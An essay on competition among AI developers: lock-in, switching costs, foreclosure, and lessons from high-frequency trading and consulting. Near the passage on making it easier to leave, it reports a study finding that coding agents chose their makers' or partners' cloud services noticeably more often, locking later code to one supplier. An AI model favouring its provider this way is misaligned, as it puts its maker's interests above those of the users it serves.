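Microsoft's Windows kept its lead far longer than any AI model has. In 1999, the judge in the US antitrust case against Microsoft found that Windows had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs throughout the decade. Programmers wrote software for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most software. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp. At its peak, OS/2 ran about 2,500 applications and had about 10% of the market, and IBM eventually gave up competing with Windows 95.

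Google's lead in web search rested partly on the data from its many searches and partly on distribution. In 2024, a US judge found that Google handled about 90% of American searches and had paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to companies such as Apple, to be the default search engine.

Coding models lack the protection that Windows got from its huge software library. OS/2 could run many older Windows programs, but not most of the newer ones written for Windows 95. A program that Claude writes runs just as well if the customer moves to Codex, and Codex can read and change it, so the programs already written with Claude do little to keep their owners with Anthropic.

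Distribution helped Google in search, but its effect in coding has been mixed. Microsoft could offer GitHub Copilot to millions of developers who already used its products, and it still lost much of the market to Cursor and then to Claude Code. Cursor's advantages were obvious to developers within days of trying it, whereas few people could tell whether another search engine was slightly better. Distribution may matter more in large companies, where employees can't always choose their own tools. That would fit a16z's finding that Copilot still leads there.

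## Can switching costs hold customers after the lead is gone?

A company that wins customers while its model is the best may keep them after rivals catch up, if switching suppliers costs them more than it is worth. Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, that customers can still switch AI models easily, but that the laboratories are working to change this.

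### Price competition between identical models

Suppose two developers sell equally good answers for $25 per million tokens, which cost each of them $5 to serve. If one cuts its price to $24, it takes every customer and earns $19 per million tokens on the whole market instead of $20 on half of it. The other can win them all back at $23. The cuts stop only at $5, where neither earns anything towards training its next model. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

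Most real markets escape the paradox somehow. Narayanan and Kapur think the sale of inference comes unusually close to meeting its conditions:

- Leading models perform much alike, and hundreds of benchmarks let buyers see this.
- Developers have similar costs, because new methods spread quickly.
- Any developer can serve customers anywhere, whereas many railways had a local monopoly.
- Developers can change prices at any time, and cheaper models make it hard for the leaders to keep prices high together.
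- Customers can switch almost for free, using tools that route requests to any developer's model.

Buyers don't treat models as identical, though, since they pay far more for closed models than for open-weight ones with the same score. The chip shortage also gives developers less reason to undercut one another, but Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end.

They add that developers couldn't make up for thin margins with volume. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years from a 5% net margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output. This calculation is probably too harsh, because net margin is normally what remains after deducting equipment costs. A developer earning 5% on that basis would already be recovering its investment.

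The historical evidence comes from six industries that needed expensive infrastructure. American railways earned about 15% a year on their capital until 1860, but then capacity caught up with demand and many went bankrupt. Telecoms companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years during the fibre boom of the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, and electricity companies also ended up with thin margins.

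Cloud computing and chip manufacturing companies did better at keeping customers. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, reward them for committing to future spending, and sell managed services that are hard to replace. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, instead thinks regulation was the main thing that kept railway, electricity and telecoms companies from capturing the value they created. If he is right, those cases are weak evidence about AI developers, because nobody regulates their prices.

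### Selling products instead of tokens

Narayanan and Kapur see two options for the laboratories: a near-monopoly, or products that customers find hard to replace. They consider a near-monopoly unlikely and call it highly implausible that self-improving AI will put one laboratory far ahead, which leaves products. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Claude Code is the same kind of product. Laboratories also send engineers to redesign customers' work around AI.

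The most ambitious product is a "digital worker", an agent that works alongside a team without someone having to open it. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major developer. An agent on every team would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which clients always pay late. A company that dropped the agent would lose that knowledge unless it could transfer it to another agent. Selling digital workers would also let laboratories compete for companies' spending on wages, which is far larger than their spending on software. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist for these reasons.

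AI products could hold customers partly through what each customer stores with its supplier, including agents' memory, indexes of company documents, custom instructions and fine-tuned models. A customer that switched to an equally good model would have to rebuild all of this. But most company data sits in systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which the laboratories don't control, and open standards could make the software that connects agents to those systems easy to replace.

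An ecosystem of third-party software can also hold customers, as it did for Windows. AI companies have little of this so far. OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Claude has too few plugins to keep customers from leaving.

Contracts can make leaving expensive through multi-year terms, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending. But large buyers can negotiate an easier exit, and antitrust authorities can examine the contracts. Bundling holds customers more effectively. When Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software, the AI seems free, and a separate supplier struggles to compete on price. This helps Google and Microsoft more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

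Habit also makes switching harder, as people get used to one tool and may forget how to do the work without it. Some grow attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. In writing or advice, where quality is hard to judge even afterwards, buyers may stay with a name they trust, as they do with lawyers.

Once customers are locked in, a laboratory could charge for results instead of tokens, for example by setting a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this to spread soon, because both sides could cheat. A customer could put three problems into one complaint, and a laboratory could close complaints without solving them.

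### When is it worth moving?

Suppose a company uses one supplier's AI agents, and moving to another would take $60,000 of engineers' time. A rival then releases a better model, worth an extra $10,000 a month to the company. Moving is worthwhile only if the rival's lead lasts more than six months. If the company expects its current supplier to catch up in four months, moving would gain it only $40,000, so it stays. A former leader can therefore keep its customers if they expect it to catch up quickly.

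Once the two models are equal, the old supplier can still charge a little more. Spread over two years, the $60,000 cost of moving comes to $2,500 a month, or 2.5% of the bill. To charge 25% more, the supplier would need customers for whom moving costs $600,000. This is why digital workers matter much more to the argument than metered tokens.

Suppliers can foresee the later profits from switching costs, so they should compete for new customers with low prices. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises this pattern as "invest then harvest". If two suppliers have equally good models, discounts to new customers may use up most of those profits. A supplier with a better model can win the same customers with a smaller discount, so a temporary lead can bring a lasting reward without further gains in capability.

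*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) describes another way to win customers early. It estimates that AI chips last one to three years, but companies spread their cost over five or six, which makes profits look higher than they are. This helps developers and their cloud partners keep raising money and selling cheaply until customers have built their work around their products. The paper considers lasting lock-in the most likely outcome, noting that few people changed their default search engine even though it took one click. But its forecast assumes that models stop improving much, and they haven't. While new models keep making more work possible, customers have more reason to switch despite the cost.

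### What happens when companies try to switch

Replacing the model in a working AI system often takes weeks of engineering. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at organisations with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month, while 13% said it took almost no effort.

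Executives seem to underestimate the work of switching AI suppliers. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports that in a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 89% had expected to be able to switch within a month. Only 42% of those who had tried said it went smoothly.

These surveys don't prove that customers are stuck with their supplier. Marshall's question would also cover a move to the same supplier's newer model. If upgrading also takes weeks of testing, switching suppliers involves less extra work. Suppliers release new models every few months and eventually retire old ones, so customers regularly have to redo much of the work that would otherwise discourage them from leaving.

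Most firms that used several models on Microsoft's Azure cloud still gave over 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than a steady division of labour, though a substantial share of these firms used a second model for at least 15% of their work. The data mostly cover OpenAI's models, so a firm using two of them may still have had only one supplier. Firms would also rely heavily on one model if they chose the best one and could easily switch. To detect lock-in, we would need to know how many firms kept their model after a clearly better one appeared.

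As cheaper models improved, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July on OpenRouter, whose customers can switch more easily than most, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Yet the number of tokens these closed models handled nearly tripled. Customers may have left existing work where it was and sent new work elsewhere, which is how a market with moderate switching costs would behave. Some companies did move everything. The startup Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

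Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also looked at how investors reacted when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Over three days, the shares of two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2% and 5%. Taboga suggests that the American companies have more protection, including their products, customers' switching costs and the guarantees they can offer. The evidence is weak, since chip shares were falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating over the same days.

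Individual subscribers appear to switch providers readily. A study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, described in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), found that paying consumers often switch or cancel.

### Which platforms do companies build on?

A company that builds its agents on a supplier's platform should be harder to win away than one that only buys tokens. In the August survey in which OpenAI led as the main platform for building agents, Marshall reports that 52 of the 75 organisations using OpenAI's platform (69%) had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (38%). OpenAI's customers may therefore be harder to win away than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic takes in more money.

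That conclusion needs better data. The sample was small, and the respondents chose to take part. The leader also changed between surveys, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, back to Microsoft in July and then to OpenAI in August. Companies can't have been rebuilding their agents every month, so most of this change probably came from differences in who answered.

Many of them are trying to avoid dependence on one supplier. A third expected to control their agents at the end of 2026 with a mix of a model developer's service and outside software, while 26% expected to rely on a managed service from a model developer or another provider. When asked for their main concern about letting a model developer run the software that controls their agents, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in.

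### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Cursor buys Claude from Anthropic and competes with Claude Code. A developer in that position can hurt a rival product by serving it more slowly, setting lower usage limits or holding back new features, even if it keeps selling to the rival at the same price. Economists call this vertical foreclosure, which means weakening rivals in one market by using control over something they need from another.

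Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells model access to rival apps and also has an app of its own. The developer gives its own app better service when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain from winning users. It grows with α, the share of an app's quality that depends on the model service, and with m, the developer's profit margin on its own app. S is that app's market share and s is each rival's. The right side is the revenue from model access that the developer puts at risk. p is what each rival pays, ρ is the chance that a rival is buying from the developer, and η is how strongly that chance responds to q, the quality of service the rivals receive.

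Suppose a model developer earns $40 a month on the tokens each user of a rival coding app consumes, and $100 a month on each user of its own app. If it slows the rival's service and 100 of the rival's 1,000 users leave, it loses $4,000 a month in token revenue. If 60 of them switch to the developer's app, it gains $6,000 a month. If the other 70 prefer apps that run on other models and only 30 switch, it gains $3,000.

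The rival can also move its remaining 900 users to another developer's model, which would cost the first developer a further $36,000 a month. In the profitable case, a 6% chance of that is enough to cancel the $2,000 gain. Foreclosure is therefore attractive when the developer's own app is very profitable, rivals depend heavily on one model, and their users have few alternatives. It becomes unprofitable when rivals can easily switch suppliers or new rivals can enter using another developer's model.

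Switching costs restore the developer's incentive to treat rivals worse. In a two-period version of the model, the developer first treats everyone equally to attract rivals, then worsens their service once they have built on its AI model. If a rival would earn $5 million a year with another supplier but would have to spend $2 million to move, the developer can worsen the rival's service until it earns only about $3 million, and the rival will still stay.

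Besanson concludes that Anthropic has little reason to favour its consumer chatbot, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses, but more reason to favour Claude Code. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic had done so. The paper also ranks companies by how much worse they would treat rivals, with Google highest at a gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the paper's own inputs, the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.05 for Google, so the trade-off between earning revenue from businesses and favouring a company's own products is a better guide than the ranking.

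Some developers have cut off rivals' access to their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the startup. Anthropic later cut off OpenAI, which had used Claude to test GPT-5. It also cut off xAI. Windsurf is the closest of these cases to foreclosure, because Anthropic was starting to sell Claude Code to the same customers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products, while Google's and OpenAI's forbid them to develop competing models.

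Brookings doubts that cutting off an app's access to a model is effective while other models are about as good. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, though few of them are near the frontier. Companies whose coding tools compete with those of their model suppliers have also kept increasing their sales. Refusing access would do more damage if the few leading developers all did it at once.

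### Making it easier to leave

Routing services such as OpenRouter weaken the incentive for foreclosure, because a rival app can use them to redirect its requests to another developer's model. But they don't remove the weeks of retesting that Marshall's respondents described. Open standards for connecting models to tools also leave some barriers to switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that suppliers still handle logins and model choice differently, and that memory services make it more expensive to take stored information elsewhere.

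AI agents could do much of the work of switching suppliers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they can convert data, test connections and manage the whole switch. If that cut the cost of the migration in the earlier example from $60,000 to $6,000, switching would pay for itself in under a month. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) likewise predicts that AI suppliers will have a weaker hold on customers than traditional business software suppliers do, because a company keeps the code that AI writes for it.

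That code can also create dependence, however. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, which several companies offered. It compared ten models whose makers or partners sell such services with three models that had no such ties. When working as agents, the models with ties chose services from their makers or partners more often, by up to 39 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest effect. When it used a Google service in the first file of a project, Google's services also made up about 90% of its choices in later files, even where the files didn't need to match. The researchers didn't test Claude, and they don't claim that the developers intended this or that customers ended up trapped. But a company that changes its model could find that its programs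 still depend on the old supplier's cloud.

Narayanan and Kapur want governments to set portability requirements and common standards before customers have too much to move. For a digital worker, portability would have to include its memory and instructions, in a form a rival's agent could use. They say American and British competition authorities have so far looked mainly at chips, data centres and models, and should look at products too.

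Portability wouldn't stop a developer from giving rival apps worse service. Besanson and Celani (2026), in an earlier paper also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose requiring developers that other companies depend on to give outside apps the same quality of service as their own, keep records of how their assistants choose between services, and offer similar customers similar terms. Auditors could send matching requests and investigate if, for instance, the slowest responses took over 15% longer for outside apps throughout a week.

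Some differences would be legitimate, since a developer's own app may run closer to the chips or reuse stored results. Besanson also warns that requiring exact equality could discourage developers from investing, and recommends allowing some difference.

The European Union already imposes related duties on the largest digital platforms under its Digital Markets Act. American law gives rival apps much less protection, because even a monopolist can usually refuse to deal with a competitor. Brookings concluded in March 2026 that the United States would need a new law and that Congress was unlikely to pass one.

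## What do trading and consulting show about small advantages?

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. When a price changes, the first firm to react takes the profit, even though it has no customers to lock in. In consulting, customers often can't tell whether they got good advice, so a slightly better consultant may earn no more than a competitor.

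### Faster traders, same prize

A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade near New York both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost together over a minute but not over a millisecond, because news takes time to travel between the two markets. A trader who sees the Chicago price rise can buy the fund before sellers have updated their prices.

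Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the median duration of these openings fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The openings stayed just as profitable, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Budish and his coauthors estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

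Competition doesn't wear away the profit from trading first on news, as it normally would, because exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if ten firms with identical equipment saw the news at the same moment, one would come first and get the whole profit. Each firm therefore gains by becoming a microsecond faster than the others, however fast they all are already, which makes this nearly a pure rank-order tournament.

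Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second and treat orders that arrive in between as simultaneous. Traders would then have to compete on price. A firm one microsecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news broke in the last moment before an auction closed, about one time in 100,000. Small differences in speed earn large rewards partly because of how exchanges choose to process orders.

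### Who wins the races?

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion messages that the London Stock Exchange exchanged with traders over 43 days in 2015. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, but these messages also include failed attempts to trade or to cancel an order in time, so researchers could see who had tried and failed.

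The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each stock's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to roughly £1,000 a day for each large stock. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide (plausibly $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The fastest firms make much of this money by trading against slower traders' outdated offers. Investors trading outside the races pay about 53p on every £10,000 they trade.

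Each race has a single winner, but no firm is far enough ahead to win most of them. Six firms together won 82% of the races, and the most successful won only 21%. The next won 18% and came first among the losers in another 27%. Luck plays some part, since small random delays inside the exchange let the slower message win about 4% of the time. The firms' shares of wins give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of no more than about 1,300, which US antitrust agencies wouldn't call highly concentrated.

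### Do the same firms stay on top?

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It measured each firm's speed by how quickly it could respond after another trader accepted one of its offers, then compared revenue by speed rank. The table converts the paper's estimates into dollars at the late-2014 exchange rate.

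| Speed rank that month | Average daily revenue from the 25 stocks |
|---|---|
| Fastest firm | $6,500 |
| Second to fifth | $3,400 |
| All others | $1,400 |

The fastest trading firm earned nearly five times as much as the slow ones. Once Baron and colleagues took rank into account, a firm's absolute speed made no clear difference to its earnings. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to 10 in 2014, but the industry's total revenue stayed about the same or rose slightly. The fastest firms made more money because they got to more trades, and they didn't earn clearly more per krona traded.

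Slow firms might have been worse in other ways too, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection. After these upgrades, three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and those that moved up improved their trading results more. Seven firms are too few to prove that speed itself brings in money, but the result supports that idea.

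Leaders tended to stay ahead from one month to the next. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. Concentration also lasted, even though new firms entered. The HHI for revenue stayed between about 2,750 and 3,540 across the five years, with no clear trend. Firms new to a stock were slower than established firms and earned less. In their first month, their daily chance of stopping trading in that stock was 1.4 percentage points higher, which adds up to about one in four over a month of trading days.

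Month-to-month persistence doesn't show that one firm can lead for a decade. If monthly persistence of 0.63 were the only factor, an advantage would shrink to about 6% of its original size in six months. Some firms have lasting strengths, so the true decline is probably slower.

Particular advantages in trading have worn out quickly. *The HFT Economy*, an anonymous essay, recounts how Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable from Chicago to New Jersey that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13 in 2010. Microwave links soon beat it, and the cable sold for $127 million in 2017. Leading firms could also lose their positions. In 2012, Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes through a software error and had to merge with its rival Getco. Virtu bought the combined company in 2017.

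The essay also cites estimates that high-frequency trading revenue in US stocks fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to under $1 billion in 2017, and attributes the fall to competition. This seems to conflict with the stable revenue in Sweden, but the two measures cover different markets and years. Calmer markets after the financial crisis could also explain part of the US decline, because fewer sudden price changes mean fewer races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the worldwide prize rose to about $7 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile.

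A few large trading firms are earning more than ever. Citadel Securities had more than $15 billion of net trading revenue in the first nine months of 2026, already above its record for all of 2025, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Most of that can't come from races like those in London, since the estimated total that all firms win from such races in the world's stock markets is far smaller. The company trades many kinds of assets and handles a large share of individual Americans' orders. Its success is stronger evidence that a fast firm can expand into other business than that speed alone stays profitable.

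### Why firms can't subscribe to an advantage in speed

Stock exchanges rent out space next to their computers, so any trading firm with enough money can have a fast connection. If every firm buys the same connection, their ranking doesn't change. When a faster connection came out in Sweden, some firms didn't take it, and others may have been unable to use it fully.

Firms therefore look for advantages that nobody else can buy. They build their own hardware and write software they keep secret. Their staff often sign agreements not to join or start a competitor. Baron and colleagues suggest that these barriers help explain why newcomers struggle.

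Microwave links between Chicago and New York carry signals about 30% faster than cable, and at first only a few trading firms had access to them. Rain and snow disrupt the links, and *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) used these disruptions as a natural experiment. It found that trading became cheaper for everyone else when bad weather removed the fastest firms' lead. The broker Themis Trading notes that more firms gained access to the links from 2013, and the lasting loss of that lead had similar effects.

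Like the connection that an exchange sells to everyone, a subscription to a frontier model doesn't change the ranking if rivals buy it too. Language models are also far too slow for these races, since a half-second answer takes about 50,000 times as long as the margin that decides a typical race. They are more useful for investments that take hours or months to pay off, where a trader profits from understanding something before others do.

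### A signal loses value when others use it

Suppose an AI model reads a company's accounts and correctly works out that its shares are $1 too cheap. A fund that acts on this pushes up the price as it buys. Suppose every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents, and all buyers pay the final price. If only one fund knew the shares were too cheap, it would make the most money by buying 50,000 of them. The price would rise by 50 cents, leaving the fund a profit of 50 cents a share, or $25,000 in total.

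If other funds get the same answer, they buy too, and their competing trades push the price closer to its true value.

| Funds with the same signal | Profit for each | Profit for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $11,100 | $22,200 |
| 10 | $830 | $8,300 |

When ten equally fast firms compete in a speed race, the prize stays the same size, but in investment analysis it shrinks by two thirds with ten funds. Translating a manual is different from investment analysis because the translation is worth the same to a company whether or not its competitors have translated theirs.

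An AI developer whose model could find such signals would face the same problem. In this example, ten funds together would pay at most $8,300 for the signal, while one fund would pay up to $25,000 for exclusive use of it. The developer might earn more by selling exclusive access or trading on its own account than by selling the model to everyone.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured a similar effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They studied 97 characteristics that researchers had said could predict share returns. Strategies based on them earned 26% less in years outside the original study, perhaps because some of the patterns had been luck. After publication, they earned 58% less. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

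In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested whether GPT-4 could predict share prices from news headlines that appeared after its training data ended. Its predictions were useful, particularly for small companies and bad news, and larger models generally did better. But the profits from trading on these predictions declined as more people began using language models. A better model can therefore help an investor, but probably only until other investors have something similar.

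Giving a model money to trade is a harder test. In late 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost around 30% or more. Alibaba's Qwen won, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Two weeks of volatile trading involve so much luck that the ranking is weak evidence of which model was better. But the contest did show that models with high scores on general benchmarks can still lose heavily.

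### What Bridgewater's model learned

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, reported in June 2026 that it had trained a model to judge financial documents better than any frontier model it tried. Its researchers describe the work in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, which sells Tinker, the training service they used.

The researchers chose six tasks from an investor's day. In three, the model had to decide whether a document mattered, such as whether a news article was relevant to a senior investor or whether a central bank's statement signalled where interest rates were going. In the other three, it had to separate new analysis from repeated text in research reports, documents and emails. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one Bridgewater's own investors had given.

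Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. Investors then wrote better instructions, and accuracy rose to the mid-70s. For example, they asked the models to sort news into three groups, because an article about a small company's share offering is financially relevant but of little interest to a fund that bets on whole economies. Software that rewrites prompts automatically didn't improve accuracy further. The best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%, just below the 80% that investors wanted before they would rely on it.

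Bridgewater built its own model by further training Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that initially scored 44.8%. The researchers bought labelled examples from outside contractors, but many of the labels were wrong. Having experts check every example would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the contractors' labels and sent the experts only the examples where the model's answer still differed from the contractors' label. They then trained on the corrected data and tested the result on examples they had set aside.

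| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model with improved prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen after Bridgewater's full training method | 84.7% |

The final model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run. Standard training on good labels left Qwen below the frontier models. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the method, such as alternating between tasks during training. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points. Other funds can copy the method, which Bridgewater has published, but not its investors' labels.

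Newer frontier models were improving only slowly on this work. GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. This fits the idea that the models lacked Bridgewater's private judgement, which a general model has no way to learn. In August, Bridgewater announced on its *AIA Labs* page another specialised model, which turns questions into database queries. It said this model also beat general-purpose models at a fraction of the cost.

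One reason for caution is that the researchers work for Bridgewater and ran the evaluation themselves. They gave the frontier models better prompts but didn't train them on the expert labels, so we don't know how a frontier model would have done with that training. OpenAI also released its newer Astra models after the study. Most importantly, the test measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors. A model could agree with them and still make no money if they were wrong, and the study doesn't report any effect on investment returns.

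Even so, the result counts against the view that whoever has the best general model captures the value. Bridgewater took a free model well behind the frontier and added something its competitors don't have. If a small edge in trading depends on private information, a frontier model sold to every fund won't provide that edge, and a fund that builds its own model has less reason to pay for the best one.

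### Why consulting clients can't see a small advantage

A trading firm learns almost immediately whether its latest improvement worked, because firms race to trade first more than 50,000 times a day in London's largest stocks alone. A consulting client might commission only two or three big projects a year. If one firm's advice succeeded 55% of the time and another's 50%, a client would need to compare roughly 1,500 projects from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

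Clients therefore rely on reputation, past relationships and recommendations. These protect an established firm even when a competitor does slightly better work. They also make it hard for a newcomer with a real advantage to prove it.

The need for more people also limits how far a consulting firm can grow. A firm whose consultants are 5% better than everyone else's can't serve the whole market with them the way a television performer can reach a whole country. To double its projects, it needs about twice as many consultants, and the new ones may be no better than its competitors'. Consulting therefore mostly lacks one of the two conditions for a superstar effect, the ability of one seller to serve the whole market.

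If AI does much of the analysis, a firm could take on more work without hiring as many people. If every firm uses the same AI, the difference in skill between firms may also shrink.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

In the best-known test of AI in consulting, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023).

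The first set had 18 tasks, all of a kind GPT-4 was good at. Consultants had to develop ideas for a new shoe, plan how to sell it and write persuasively about it. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher.

Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test raised their scores by 43% with AI, compared with 17% for the top half. At those rates, AI would erase an initial gap of up to 22% between a strong consultant and a weak one. Some of the difference in improvement may come from luck, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, even without help.

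The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that seemed to support one brand and interview notes that supported another. Without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. The group with prompt training did worst, and many of its members accepted a convincing but wrong answer.

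Consultants with GPT-4 had better ideas on average, but Boston Consulting Group reported that their ideas were 41% less varied than those of consultants without it. A client who hired three firms using the same model might therefore get three versions of the same advice. This is a milder form of the crowded signal in trading, because a product idea is worth less when competitors have it too.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably handle the difficult task well. But consultants still have to work out what these models can and can't do.

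### Does AI narrow the gap between professionals?

Later evidence suggests that AI narrows gaps between workers in routine work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it partly spread their methods to everyone else.

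*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a field experiment in product development with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well with AI as experienced colleagues.

The results were different for small business owners. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) studied 640 owners in Kenya and gave some of them an AI adviser they could message on their phones. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for and received plenty of advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, for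 which the advice may have been less useful.

The studies are consistent with each other if AI is better at doing a defined task than at choosing one. It narrows gaps in performance when someone else has set the task, as a manager does for a junior consultant, but can widen them when people have to decide what to ask and which answers to act on. If that is right, AI will make junior consultants more alike while senior judgement becomes more valuable. The evidence for this is thin, since a business owner in Kenya and a partner in a consulting firm face very different decisions.

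All of these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, but comparing people who use different models is more useful for judging a small lead. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, asked more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. At that rate, a two-month lead saves about 1.4% of a consultant's time, or roughly 35 minutes in a 40-hour week. Gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps, although agents have improved a great deal since.

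A consulting firm with the best model would hardly notice an advantage that small, and its clients certainly wouldn't. The lead would matter more if a new model could do a whole piece of work that the old one couldn't.

### When AI laboratories sell consulting

AI developers have begun doing consulting work themselves. In 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million to customise its models and build applications for large customers. Its engineers work inside the customer's organisation, an approach that the software company Palantir made popular. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a new AI services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to help medium-sized businesses use Claude.

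If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that reorganising work is the main obstacle for customers, a laboratory that helps with it can sell more tokens afterwards. The agents it installs may also be hard to replace.

But the laboratories then face the same limit as consultants, because each project needs people. OpenAI would need 1,000 contracts worth $10 million each to match its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Services will therefore probably remain a way to sell models rather than a large source of profit.

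The laboratories also depend on established consulting firms to reach customers. In October 2025, Deloitte said it would make Claude available to its 470,000 employees. In December, Accenture and Anthropic announced a business group with about 30,000 Accenture employees trained on Claude. Accenture also partners with OpenAI. Unlike a laboratory's own consultants, who have a reason to recommend their employer's model, a consultancy that works with several developers can recommend whichever model is best for a client that month.

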